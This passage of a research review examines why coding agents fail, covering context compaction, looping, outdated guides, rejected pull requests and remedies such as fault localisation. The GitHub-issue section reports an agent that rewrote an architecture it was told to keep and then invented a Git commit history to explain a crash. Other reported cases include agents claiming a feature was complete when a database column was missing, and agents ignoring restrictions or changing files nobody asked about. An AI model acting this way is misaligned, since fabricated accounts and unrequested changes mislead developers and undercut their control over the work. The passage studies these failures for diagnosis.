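|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 3 solved | 2 of 3 solved |
| Irrelevant documents added | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
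| Irrelevant code inside files that the agent must edit | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| The same, with the library renamed | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

An agent can skip an irrelevant document but not a file it has to edit. The total amount of reading does not explain the failures, since Claude Code read less in the version with extra code in its files (a median of 24,200 bytes of file content) than in the original repository (35,497 bytes).

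The samples are very small, though. The two agents together solved 4 of 6 runs in the original repository and 3 of 12 with the extra code. If the extra code had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. In a separate set of 12 runs, split evenly between the two versions, every run failed, though each passed between 97.5% and 98.7% of the tests. The agents therefore also struggled without the extra code, and the harm from irrelevant code remains a plausible guess. Mohammadi and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory.

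The evidence on tokens is much stronger. Six combinations of model and harness completed tasks of three sizes, and all 144 runs passed every test. Cumulative input ranged from 293,882 to 3,752,134 tokens, a 12.8-fold difference, but the most text the model received at any one step differed only 1.8-fold. The larger totals came mainly from sending the same context more often.

The number of steps explains the gap in input tokens. The combination that used the fewest made five tool calls, and the one that used the most made 79. Cumulative input divided by tool calls is about 59,000 tokens for the first and 47,000 for the second, so the second did not have a fuller context window. Because most of its input came from a cache, its bill would not have been 12.8 times as high.

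The extra steps also did not make up for missing facts. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld four of eight numbers, five combinations completed between 50% and 53% of the work, even though their token use had differed 12.5-fold when they had all eight.

**Splitting the work.** When several agents share a task, each has a shorter context, but a fact one agent finds may never reach the others. On the Pydantic migration, whose parts depend on each other, Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 runs when it divided the work and 3 of 3 when it did not. Claude Code succeeded in 1 of 6 runs when it divided the work and 1 of 3 when it did not. On twelve independent fixes, both agents succeeded in all three runs either way, and Claude Code took 116 seconds with the work divided and 167.5 seconds without.

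These samples are also tiny, but the pattern makes sense for layered code. If one agent adds the discount to the service while another changes the page, both could write otherwise good code but use different names for the same field. They would need to agree on the contract first, or one would have to check the response the other's code produces.

### Written rules that contradict the code

An agent's context can contain a wrong fact as well as all the facts it needs. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote a standard that contradicted a repository's code. For example, the standard required amounts of money in whole cents, while the code used decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. In all 39 runs, the agents followed the standard on every point where the two conflicted. They also did so when the researchers reversed the two, so that the standard required the worse practice and the code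 used the better one.

A further test compared a correct standard, no standard and an outdated one, with ten runs each and 3,385 decisions in total:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the good code | 100% |
| Only the good code | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

An outdated standard was therefore worse than no standard. The tasks apparently included an instruction to reread the standard, so it is less surprising that the agents followed it, and the result is less general. An agent that found an old document by chance might trust it less.

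The disputed points concerned coding practice within one layer. But if agents treat rules about architecture the same way, an old guide's instruction to calculate prices in the page could lead an agent to put the coupon rule there, even if every newer feature in the shop calculates prices in the service.

### No link on real repositories

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether agents that had read the relevant files succeeded more often on SWE-bench Verified, and found no link. Their score measured how many of an edited file's neighbours the agent had recently read, where a neighbour is a file that imports it or that it imports. In 122 suitable runs from 100 tasks, a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 49% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

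This does not refute the idea that agents need certain facts, because the models may have known these popular repositories from training. The score is also crude, since import links revealed only 40% of the dependencies in the tasks with secret numbers, where the researchers knew all of them. Import links would be even less useful in the shop, where no import connects the page to the service.

But the null result means that the exact relationship between missing facts and failed tests has been found only in artificial tasks. Nobody has shown that the number of missing facts predicts which repairs fail in a real web application.

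### Where longer input does harm

*WitnessGym (2026)* provides some of the strongest recent evidence that longer contexts hurt agents' work with code. Agents had to write tests that expose bugs in 400 cases, all involving a reversed condition. The benchmark grouped the cases by the length of the execution context, roughly the part of the program's run that matters for the bug. From the shortest group to the longest, the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 80% to 52%, and that of OpenHands with Devstral 2 fell from 44% to 20%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points.

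With 100 cases in each group, these declines are too large to be due to chance. But a longer execution context also gives the agent more to work out, including intermediate states and the steps to set up the test. The agents had this difficulty whether or not the benchmark gave them the execution context.

Earlier tests also found that performance falls as the context grows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes LONGCODEU, a 2025 benchmark that tested nine models on eight tasks of understanding long code. Performance declined substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models' advertised context windows ranged from 128,000 to one million. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites a steeper fall, from 29% to 3%, in a strong model's score on a software engineering benchmark as the context grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Newer models may handle such lengths better.

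LONGCODEU conflicts less with the distance test by Mohammadi and colleagues when the lengths are in the same unit. The tool-using agent in that test had no trouble up to about 32,000 tokens, which is where the decline in LONGCODEU begins.

The 96 programming tasks went well past that point without any decline, so length alone can't explain the difference. How the agent has to use the text probably matters more. Copying one labelled number or repeating a familiar rule requires little of the surrounding context, while understanding long code requires combining many parts of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that a model may retrieve a single fact from 128,000 tokens but handle far less when a change depends on relationships among several files. Work on a layered application usually depends on such relationships, though a repair as small as the missing discount needs only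 three facts from three short files.

The kind of irrelevant text may matter too, since an old copy of the order service is harder to ignore than filler unrelated to the task. The decoys in *REPOMIRAGE* were near-copies of the right file. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from material saved from related tasks. Well-chosen summaries helped most. When agents retrieved material freely, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material sometimes made the results worse.

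Mohammadi and colleagues propose a better experiment, which would pause an agent just before an edit, copy its state and vary only one required fact. The fact would be absent from one copy, early in the history in another, recent in a third, and repeated just before the edit in the fourth. Irrelevant text would keep the copies equally long. In the shop, the fact could be the line in which the page reads `order.discount`. If agents did worse with the early version than with the recent one, distance from the edit would be hurting their performance. If only the copy without the line failed, the agents would have needed only to have the fact somewhere in their context.

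### What compaction removes

Compaction shortens the context but can delete a fact the agent needs, so its effect on success depends on whether the long context or the missing fact does more harm. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared summarising the history with hiding old tool outputs.

| Model | Old outputs hidden | History summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54.8% solved | 53.8% solved |
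| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 36.0% |

With extended reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points higher when the harness hid the old outputs. This simpler method was also consistently the cheapest. *The Complexity Trap* concludes that the most recent context is often enough for these agents. Hiding outputs may also work because an agent can take one more step to reopen a file whose contents have disappeared. It can't recover a user's early remark this way if a summary omits it.

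*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) nevertheless names summarisation as the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A summary is hard to get right because the model must write it before it knows what the rest of the task will require. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes it as a prediction of what the session will need later. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) points out that a later edit may require an identifier or piece of code that did not seem important when the agent first saw it.

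Suppose the shop's agent summarises its work after reading the page but before finding the fault. It might write "The order page subtracts any discount from the subtotal", which is accurate and sensible but omits whether the field is called `discount` or `discountAmount`. The agent will need that name when it edits the service.

Summaries can delete findings, and *Wait...what was I doing?* notes that they can also alter what appears settled and how cautious the agent should be. For example, a summary could turn "the checkout may not be saving discounts" into "the checkout does not save discounts", leaving the agent with a false premise and without the observation that led to it. Of the 13 harnesses in *Inside the Scaffold*, only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries.

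OpenAI acknowledged a related problem when it released GPT-6 Astra: each compaction can omit why an earlier fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent without that information may try the same fix again. In Codex, the model can now keep notes that persist when the context window fills, instead of compressing the same details repeatedly. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex has also warned users that long conversations and repeated compactions can reduce accuracy, and interprets this as an admission that repeated compaction does harm. But the warning covers both causes, so it doesn't help separate their effects.

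*AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to replace its history with a summary, ideally when it has finished one stage of the work. The original task always stays in the context unchanged. To check whether the summaries themselves helped, the researchers ran the same trained model but ignored its requests to summarize. It passed fewer tests without the summaries.

So the agent did worse when the harness deleted less of the history, and a shortage of facts cannot easily explain that. The full history may have distracted the agent or filled its context window. However, this model had learned in training to work from summaries, so a long, uncompacted history may have been harder for it than for an agent without that training.

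### Eight requests in a row

Developers often ask for one change after another, and each change can break something that worked before. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured this with 542 short Python tasks. Each task began with a request for a function, followed by seven requests to validate the input, accept more kinds of input, add a cache, add a feature, turn the function into a class, add logging and make the algorithm faster. Each of these seven requests included an instruction to preserve earlier behaviour. After each answer, the researchers reran the tests for the original function.

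| Model | Tests passed after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 7 | After request 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 49.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 47.7% | 31.6% |

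Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks ended with fewer tests passing than at the beginning. Much of the decline came early. GPT-4o lost 14.3 of its 17.8 points by the third request, when its programs averaged only 28 lines, so a long context cannot have caused that loss.

Four of the researchers labelled 384 failures. They attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new and earlier requirements and 21.1% to context loss, meaning that the model forgot or only partly recalled an earlier requirement. The sample includes 48 failures on the first request, when there were no earlier requirements to forget. Without these, conflicts account for 64% of failures and context loss for 24%. In most of the remaining 12%, the code had grown so much that the model cut it off or made syntax errors.

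The most common conflict was a new check that rejected valid input. In the shop, a developer might ask the agent to validate coupon codes, and the agent might write a check that accepts only capital letters, although `save20` had worked before. The agent may retain the requirement that old coupons keep working and still fail to detect that its check rejects some of them.

A model that has forgotten a requirement will often write code that conflicts with it, so it is hard to tell forgetting from conflict by reading the code. Ma and colleagues also ran a more direct experiment. In some conversations, they restated all the earlier changes before each new request. In others, they ran the original tests after each change, and if fewer passed than before, they restored the model's last working version and let it try once more.

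| Method | DeepSeek-V3, request 1 | DeepSeek-V3, request 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, request 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, request 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 87.6% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 31.6% |
| Restated changes | 91.2% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 35.8% |
| Tests and a retry | 91.1% | 87.9% | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| Both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 76.1% | 42.3% |

The reminders helped DeepSeek-V3 less than its final scores suggest. The methods only began with the second request, so differences between the scores after the first request are random variation. Measured from those first scores, DeepSeek-V3 lost 11.8 points without help, 11.1 with reminders, and 3.2 with tests and a retry. If forgetting had been the main cause of the decline, reminders should have helped much more.

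The result for tests and a retry somewhat overstates their benefit, because the same tests triggered the retry and produced the final score. Many web applications have no comparable tests, as Wang and Meng found when they looked for usable suites in PHP applications. The models were also old, wrote single functions and had no tools to run code or search files. A current agent working on the shop could test its own changes, but it would have to preserve contracts spread over several files, some of which might never have appeared in the conversation.

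## Reports from developers and deployed agents

Researchers chose the tasks in those experiments. Developers who use agents for their own work also provide evidence, through ratings, complaints, chat logs and reviews of proposed changes. These sources confirm that agents loop and lose track of instructions in everyday use. They include much less about edits in the wrong layer, partly because developers may not notice them.

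### Disliked sessions at Meta

Thousands of developers at Meta use a coding agent in VS Code, where they can mark its work with "Like" or "Dislike". In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of disliked sessions and sorted the problems into specification drift, reasoning problems and tool call failures.

| Problem | What the agent does | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift: instructions not followed | Ignores a restriction, a correction or a key detail | 15.95% |
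| Specification drift: unrequested changes | Edits code or files outside the request | 6.62% |
| Reasoning problems: infinite loops | Repeats actions or reasoning with little progress | 5.21% |
| Tool call failures | Keeps sending invalid calls or ignores their errors | 14.02% |
| At least one of these | | 29.2% |

The disliked sessions could show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are. For the shares in the table, Nanda and colleagues had a language model check about 42,800 sessions, sampled at random from five weeks of use. They required at least 80% of the sessions it flagged for a problem to actually have that problem, but they do not report how many problems it missed.

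The model checked for infinite loops by looking for the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row, repeated edits to one file, or long reasoning that led nowhere. It could assess these signs in context, whereas IDE-Bench uses fixed thresholds. The category differs from an exploration loop, in which an agent may open one irrelevant file after another without repeating a call. It also includes agents that keep making and testing the same bad repair, although they are editing rather than exploring.

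The other two failures have no category of their own. An agent that forgets a requirement falls under "instructions not followed", as does one that remembers the requirement and ignores it. The coupon rule in the shop's page would probably fit none of the four categories, because the developer asked for a correct price and the edit appears to provide one.

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of sessions, compared with 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it looped more often (3.59% against 2.18%). Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, so the increase in looping may not be due to the model itself.

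### What happened when Wink intervened

Wink is the system that Nanda and colleagues built to correct these problems during a session. Every few steps, a second model reads the log while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, Wink adds a message to the agent's conversation, which the developer does not see. For example, if an agent keeps reopening an unchanged file, the message tells it to stop and use the contents already in its history. (This advice would not help if compaction had removed the contents.)

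A language model then read the next 15 steps and judged whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress:

| Problem | Sessions with one intervention | Recovered | Sessions with several | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 963 | 94.3% | 2,414 | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | 2,604 | 91.6% | 1,531 | 87.9% |
| Specification drift | 1,627 | 87.8% | 1,415 | 78.5% |
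| All | 5,194 | 90.9% | 5,360 | 79.1% |

The abstract emphasises the 90% recovery rate after a single intervention. That figure makes recovery look more likely than it is overall, because an agent that recovers after the first message often needs no second one, so easy cases are concentrated in the single-intervention group. Reasoning problems have the highest recovery rate in that group, but 71% of sessions with these problems needed several interventions. With both groups combined, their recovery rate is 80%, the lowest of the three classes.

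Some agents would also have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues noticed when a message arrived late. Two comparisons allow for this. In the first, Wink checked about 1,500 sessions every five steps but sent messages in only half of them. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks in the sessions without messages and 15.1% in those with them. In the second, Meta ran Wink on half of its live traffic for 15 days. Compared with the other half, sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens, engineers intervened 4.2% less often, and the share of failed tool calls was 5.07% instead of 5.29%.

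These benefits are probably real but much smaller than a 90% recovery rate suggests. Most sessions had no problem to correct, and some agents ignored the messages. In a sample that the team read, this was the most common reason for not recovering (37%). Nanda and colleagues also don't report whether the final code was correct, and a message that ends a search could make an agent edit the wrong file sooner.

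### Failures that users reported on GitHub

Users of coding tools often report serious failures as GitHub issues, which are public problem reports. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. They looked for safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary work. A vote among three language models narrowed the issues to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of these.

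Three annotators labeled what went wrong in each issue and which factors contributed, and an issue could have more than one label. In two checks during training, on 30 and 39 issues, the new annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author (kappa of 0.93 and 1.00). The most common factor, found in 244 issues (44.6%), was a failure to give the user's restrictions enough priority. In 105 issues (19.2%), the agent lost track of the true state of the system during a long session or between sessions, which the paper calls contextual retrieval failure.

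In one such case, an agent relied on an eight-day-old `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds notes and instructions for Claude Code, and did not check the production code. It concluded that the login process was broken and proposed to delete working code and rebuild the feature. This resembles the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents followed an outdated standard over the code in front of them. Al Hasan and Biswas use the login case as their example of "contextual forgetting", a label they gave to 89 issues, but it may not be context loss in the sense used here, since the agent may never have read the current code in that session.

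In one case, a user told an agent to keep the existing architecture of a data-collection layer, but the agent rewrote it. When the new code crashed, the agent invented a history of Git commits to explain the crash. It later wrote, "I kept trying different fixes without understanding the root cause", which suggests a repair loop like those in the annotated benchmark runs. In a separate issue, an agent called service methods and queried database tables that did not exist, without first checking the schema.

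These reports are good evidence of what users experienced but weaker evidence of causes, because they rarely include the agent's full log. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the rewritten layer to the model's attention favouring the main task over restrictions, but nobody can verify that from an issue report. The agent's confession is not strong evidence either, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the real cause.

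The number of issues labelled contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer context windows may explain the drop, but the issues do not consistently record which model the user was using.

### Complaints and the failures nobody notices

Only 2 of the 547 issues (0.4%) involved an agent stuck in a loop, while Wink's classifier found loops in 5.21% of sessions at Meta. These figures don't show whether agents loop less outside Meta. Al Hasan and Biswas kept only reports of harm, which can leave out loops that only waste time and money, such as an agent repeatedly reading the same file. Their percentages are also shares of confirmed failures, and the number of sessions that went well is unknown, so complaints can show that a pattern occurs but not how often.

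Complaints also exaggerate how common easily noticed failures are compared with hidden ones. Suppose agents loop in 100 sessions and put the coupon rule in the shop's page in 100 others. Developers soon see that a looping agent is making no progress, so perhaps 60 complain. The page with the coupon rule shows the right price, so perhaps only 5 developers notice the fault and complain. Loops would then look twelve times as common as misplaced edits, although both happened equally often.

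The random sample at Meta avoids part of this problem. But developers would not have given a dislike for a failure they never noticed, so the classifier would have no category in which to count it.

### Corrections in developers' chat logs

Unlike surveys, chat logs don't rely on developers remembering when an agent lost context or changed the wrong place, but both can miss failures that developers didn't notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their logs public. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. After a second pass removed poorly supported claims, 16,118 episodes remained. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

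Context loss was a cause of about 690 of the episodes (4.30%). These came from at most 3.4% of sessions. Typically, the agent went back to an earlier interface design or deleted something the developer had asked it to keep.

The true figure is probably higher, because Tang and colleagues count only context that an agent fails to carry from one conversation turn to the next. They also shortened long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters before GPT-5.4 read them. If the shop's agent saw `discount: 20` at step 3 and contradicted it at step 25 of the same turn, the shortened text would often omit both steps. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause for 26.85% of episodes, and in a sample of 100, its cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

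The category closest to edits in the wrong place is wrong diagnosis of the project (11.56% of episodes), in which the agent misunderstands the code or blames the wrong cause. In 41% of these cases, the agent acted before gathering enough information. This fits the annotated benchmark runs, where unchecked assumptions were the most common cause of failure.

Two of the examples come from web development or closely resemble it. In one, a site failed to build on the hosting service Netlify because of warnings in files such as `FareEstimator.js`. The agent said that these files did not exist in the project and that old Netlify settings were to blame. The developer ran the build again and got an error from the same file. In the other, an agent confirmed that all ten parts of a feature were complete, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, the database returned an error because it had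 no `extra_ips` column. This resembles the delivery note that never reached the shop's schema, although that failure did not raise a database error. The agent may have omitted the database change, or written it and never applied it.

The developers in this study had installed tools that record their sessions, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than average. The count also excludes cases where developers fixed the agent's code themselves without mentioning it.

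### Rejected and reverted changes

On GitHub, an agent can propose a change as a pull request, which the project's developers merge into the code or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that developers had merged 71.5% of them. The merge rate was 84% for documentation and 64% for bug fixes.

They read 600 rejected pull requests to find out why projects reject agents' work. Three other teams did the same with samples from the same collection: Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, 2026); Alam, Mondal and Roy (*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, 2026); and Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026).

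| Study | Rejected pull requests | Incorrect or incomplete code | Failed tests or builds | No clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600, all kinds | 6% | 17% | 38% (no real review) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes | 6% | 7% | 49% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 15% | 20% | 4% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, all kinds | 36% together with failed tests | (included at left) | 33% |

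Most of the other rejections had little to do with code quality. For example, the project had already solved the problem another way, or a bot closed the pull request for inactivity.

None of the four studies has a category for edits in the wrong file or layer. The nearest is the wrong repository, which accounts for 2 of the 306 fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues read. A misplaced fix could be among the incorrect code, the failed tests or the rejections without a reason. The two studies of bug fixes disagree widely about how many rejections had no clear reason, so readers of the same kind of record evidently infer different amounts from it. (Alam and colleagues also included OpenAI Codex, which Abujadallah and colleagues left out.)

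Merging a pull request doesn't prove the fix is good either. 79% of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues sampled had no visible round of corrections. Some reviewers may have checked the code carefully and found nothing to change, but others may have looked only briefly.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that some agents' pull requests were rejected because the agents lacked access to information they needed, such as private data or code in a separate repository. If a company keeps its web pages and its server in different repositories, an agent working on a page may be unable to read the server code that supplies the page's data.

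Reviewers' comments offer a more direct way to look for missed code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, which would correspond to a rise from 6.5% to about 8.6%.

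Some of these comments may identify a place the agent should have edited, but others only recommend an existing function or point to an example to follow. The name-matching program also missed many references. Human pull requests in mostly the same repositories showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people. People may therefore overlook relevant code elsewhere in a large project about as often as agents do, at least in the cases reviewers notice.

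Developers also revert some changes after accepting them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that they reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits, while the rate for OpenHands was 34% higher than the human rate. Revert rates leave out code that developers discard or rewrite before committing it, so a low rate does not show that an agent's code was good. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits.

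The same study checked who had last changed a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Agents had made that change less often than their share of commits would predict. This is mildly reassuring about agents' code in general, but the method can miss misplaced edits. If an agent puts the coupon rule in the page and a developer later repairs only the service, a person may have made the last change to the service, so the agent's mistake would not be counted.

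### Web applications and other software

None of these studies compares web applications with other software on how often agents loop, lose context or edit the wrong place. One of them, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), reports web projects separately, but only for pull requests related to security. Developers merged 62.1% of the 606 such pull requests in web projects, 63.7% in data and machine-learning projects, 60.2% in enterprise software and 56.2% in systems software. The web figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so it is practically the same as the figures for data and machine-learning projects and enterprise software.

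*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) treats user interface work as a separate category and finds that developers merged a growing share of agents' interface changes over time. The agents may have improved, but the study suggests that developers may also have learned to write better prompts and become more willing to trust agents' code.

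## Trials of remedies: better locations, repository guides and runtime evidence

A trial of a remedy can reveal why an agent failed, which merge rates and complaints rarely do. If agents fix more bugs when told where to look, some of their failures must have come from trouble finding the right location. These trials need careful comparisons because a remedy often brings other help, such as an extra attempt or a hint about the solution. Almost all trials so far used Python libraries or small programs rather than layered web applications.

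### Giving agents a location and a diagnosis

SHERLOC finds the fault and leaves the repair to another agent, much as RepoAnchor has one agent describe the code for another. A reasoning model starts with the bug report and a list of the repository's files. At each turn, it can open a file, search for text, view the file tree or look up which files import one another. It has at most 20 turns and uses about five on average. If the model keeps repeating an unproductive call, the harness adds a warning, and on the last turn it adds an instruction to answer with the information gathered so far. The answer lists files and line ranges and gives the likely cause, an idea for the fix, the related code and the tests to update for each. The repair agent receives this answer along with the bug report.

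Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, tested the system on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its first choice was a file from the reference patch in 88% of tasks, a hit rate of 0.88. They then ran five repair models in two harnesses, with and without SHERLOC's findings:

| Repair model | Own hit rate (SWE-agent) | Solved alone (SWE-agent) | Solved with findings (SWE-agent) | Change in OpenHands |
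|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.56 | 45.2% | 53.2% | +8.6 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.76 | 38.8% | 49.4% | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.77 | 44.7% | 54.0% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.87 | 63.0% | 63.0% | +1.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.90 | 74.4% | 70.4% | −5.0 |

The average gain over all ten combinations was 4.39 points. The abstract reports 5.95 because it uses only the better of two versions for each combination. One of those versions relied on a judge that was given the correct patch, which a developer with an unsolved bug would not have.

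Weaker agents gained more partly because their own hit rates were further below SHERLOC's. Tasks in which an agent edited no existing source file also count as misses, so a low hit rate does not necessarily mean that it edited the wrong files. Qwen3-Coder-Next made no such edit in 195 of its 500 runs with SWE-agent. When it did edit, it hit a correct file about 92% of the time, as often as MiniMax-M2.5, though the tasks it left unedited may have been the hardest, which would raise this figure. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model in the same harness looped or ran out of budget in 95% of its failures. SHERLOC therefore probably helped this model more by getting it to make an edit than by steering it away from wrong files. In OpenHands, the share of tasks for which the model produced no patch fell from 26.6% to 16.2%.

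The results suggest that editing the wrong file is seldom the main problem for stronger agents. MiniMax-M2.5 with SWE-agent failed 128 tasks and missed the correct file in only about 52. Even if all 52 were among the failures, it had edited a correct file in at least 76 of the failed tasks (59%). In some of those, it may still have missed a second file or changed the wrong function. SHERLOC named exactly the right files in 371 tasks. Among these, repair agents solved 82.5% of the tasks where its line ranges covered the whole reference patch and 59.9% of the others, although patches that are easier to cover may also be easier to write.

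A correct diagnosis still helped the strong agents. When GPT-5.2 wrote the findings after seeing the correct patch, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 89.2% of tasks with SWE-agent and Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 86.2%. Such findings may come close to stating the fix, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the location. The ordinary trial can't show this either, because no group received locations without an explanation.

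Wrong findings, taken from a different task, lowered MiniMax-M2.5's success rate in SWE-agent from 74.4% to 61.0%. SHERLOC also made the mistake described earlier for Django's `MultiValueField`, attributing the fault to the validation code, and an agent that relies on such a finding starts in the wrong layer.

SHERLOC uses about 28,600 tokens per task, but total token use still fell by 23.1% on average because the repair agents searched less. Costs probably fell by less, since SHERLOC's model is larger than most of the repair models. All the tasks were in Python, and none involved a web page, a server and a database together.

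### Guides to the repository

A developer can also describe the repository once, in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that these files, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, contain architectural patterns, test commands and coding conventions. Trials have produced conflicting results on whether these files help.

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports the largest gain. Each of 12 Python repositories started with a short guide made from an automatic summary of the code's structure and some general advice. A language model then invented ten bugs, tried to fix each in a single response, judged its attempts and proposed changes to the guide. After three to five rounds, the guide for Django contained specific instructions, such as how to trace a constraint through the migration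 code.

The same agent, with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attempted SWE-bench Verified four times under each condition:

| Guide | Solved | Patches that the tests could evaluate | Solved, of those patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 41.7% | 61.0% |
| Initial guide | 28.3% | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Refined guide | 33.0% | 56.2% | 58.6% |

The refined guide did best in all four trials. Shepard and Albrecht think it mainly helped the agent reach the correct file. In the 31 tasks that the agent consistently solved only with this guide, the bug report typically named a public class or function, but the fix was in an internal module. They acknowledge that they did not test this explanation by removing the file information from the guide.

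The table suggests a somewhat different explanation. A patch to the wrong file often applies without trouble and then fails the tests, so it still counts as a patch that the tests could evaluate. If the guide had mostly corrected wrong files, the last column should have risen. Instead, the agent produced a usable patch more often. Some of the added rules also seem to contain invented locations, such as `django/core/tests/test_checks.py`, when Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level directory. The workflow in the guide (reproduce the bug, trace it, then edit) may have mattered more than the file names.

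Preparing a guide takes about 100 model calls and a million tokens per repository, and the agent then used 56% more prompt tokens per task than without one. The model had only 16,000 tokens of context, far less than current agents have, so the gain may not carry over to them.

Guides lowered the success rate of another model, Nemotron 3 Nano. It solved 28.4% of tasks with no guide, 24.6% with the initial guide, 27.0% with a guide it had refined itself and only 13.2% with Qwen's refined guide. Nemotron often responded to the detailed instructions by describing what it would do instead of running commands. When it finished normally, its patches were as good as before, but it did so much less often.

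Other trials found no clear benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents followed the files' instructions and did more testing and exploration, but their results were not significantly better. Shepard and Albrecht, describing what appears to be the same study, cite a drop of about 3% in the success rate when a language model wrote the files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on three Python repositories and also found no gain in correctness. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasteful runs of the full test suite. That trial could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points, so it does not contradict the 7.5-point gain from refined guides.

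None of these results concerns the layers of a web application. A guide for the shop could state that services choose which fields the API returns, which would help an agent find the missing discount. The guide would have to be kept up to date, because agents may follow outdated instructions even when the code contradicts them.

### Maps of calls and imports

Code maps let an agent look up connections instead of searching for names. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, CodeGraph, which supports 22 languages, including JavaScript and TypeScript. Given a function's name, CodeGraph returns the function's source code, its callers and the functions it calls.

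In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) switched a code index on and off in their own harness, SuperCoder, with the model fixed as Claude Opus 4.7. The index combines a call graph with search by text and by meaning. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) added five kinds of map to Claude Code running the smaller model Haiku 4.5. The maps showed how definitions nest, which functions call each other, which files import each other, what the documentation describes, or a mixture of these.

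| Trial | Tasks | Without map | With map | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola and colleagues, repair | 91 | 41.9% solved | 50.4% | No significant change per task |
| Sepidband and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 253 | 49.0% solved | 44.3–50.6% | 17–26% fewer tokens |
| Sepidband and colleagues, security repair | 166 | 28.9% solved | 34.3% (call graph) | Fewer tokens, more time |
| Sepidband and colleagues, finding faulty Linux files | 152 | 71.7% found | 75.7–82.9% | 25–39% fewer tokens, more time |

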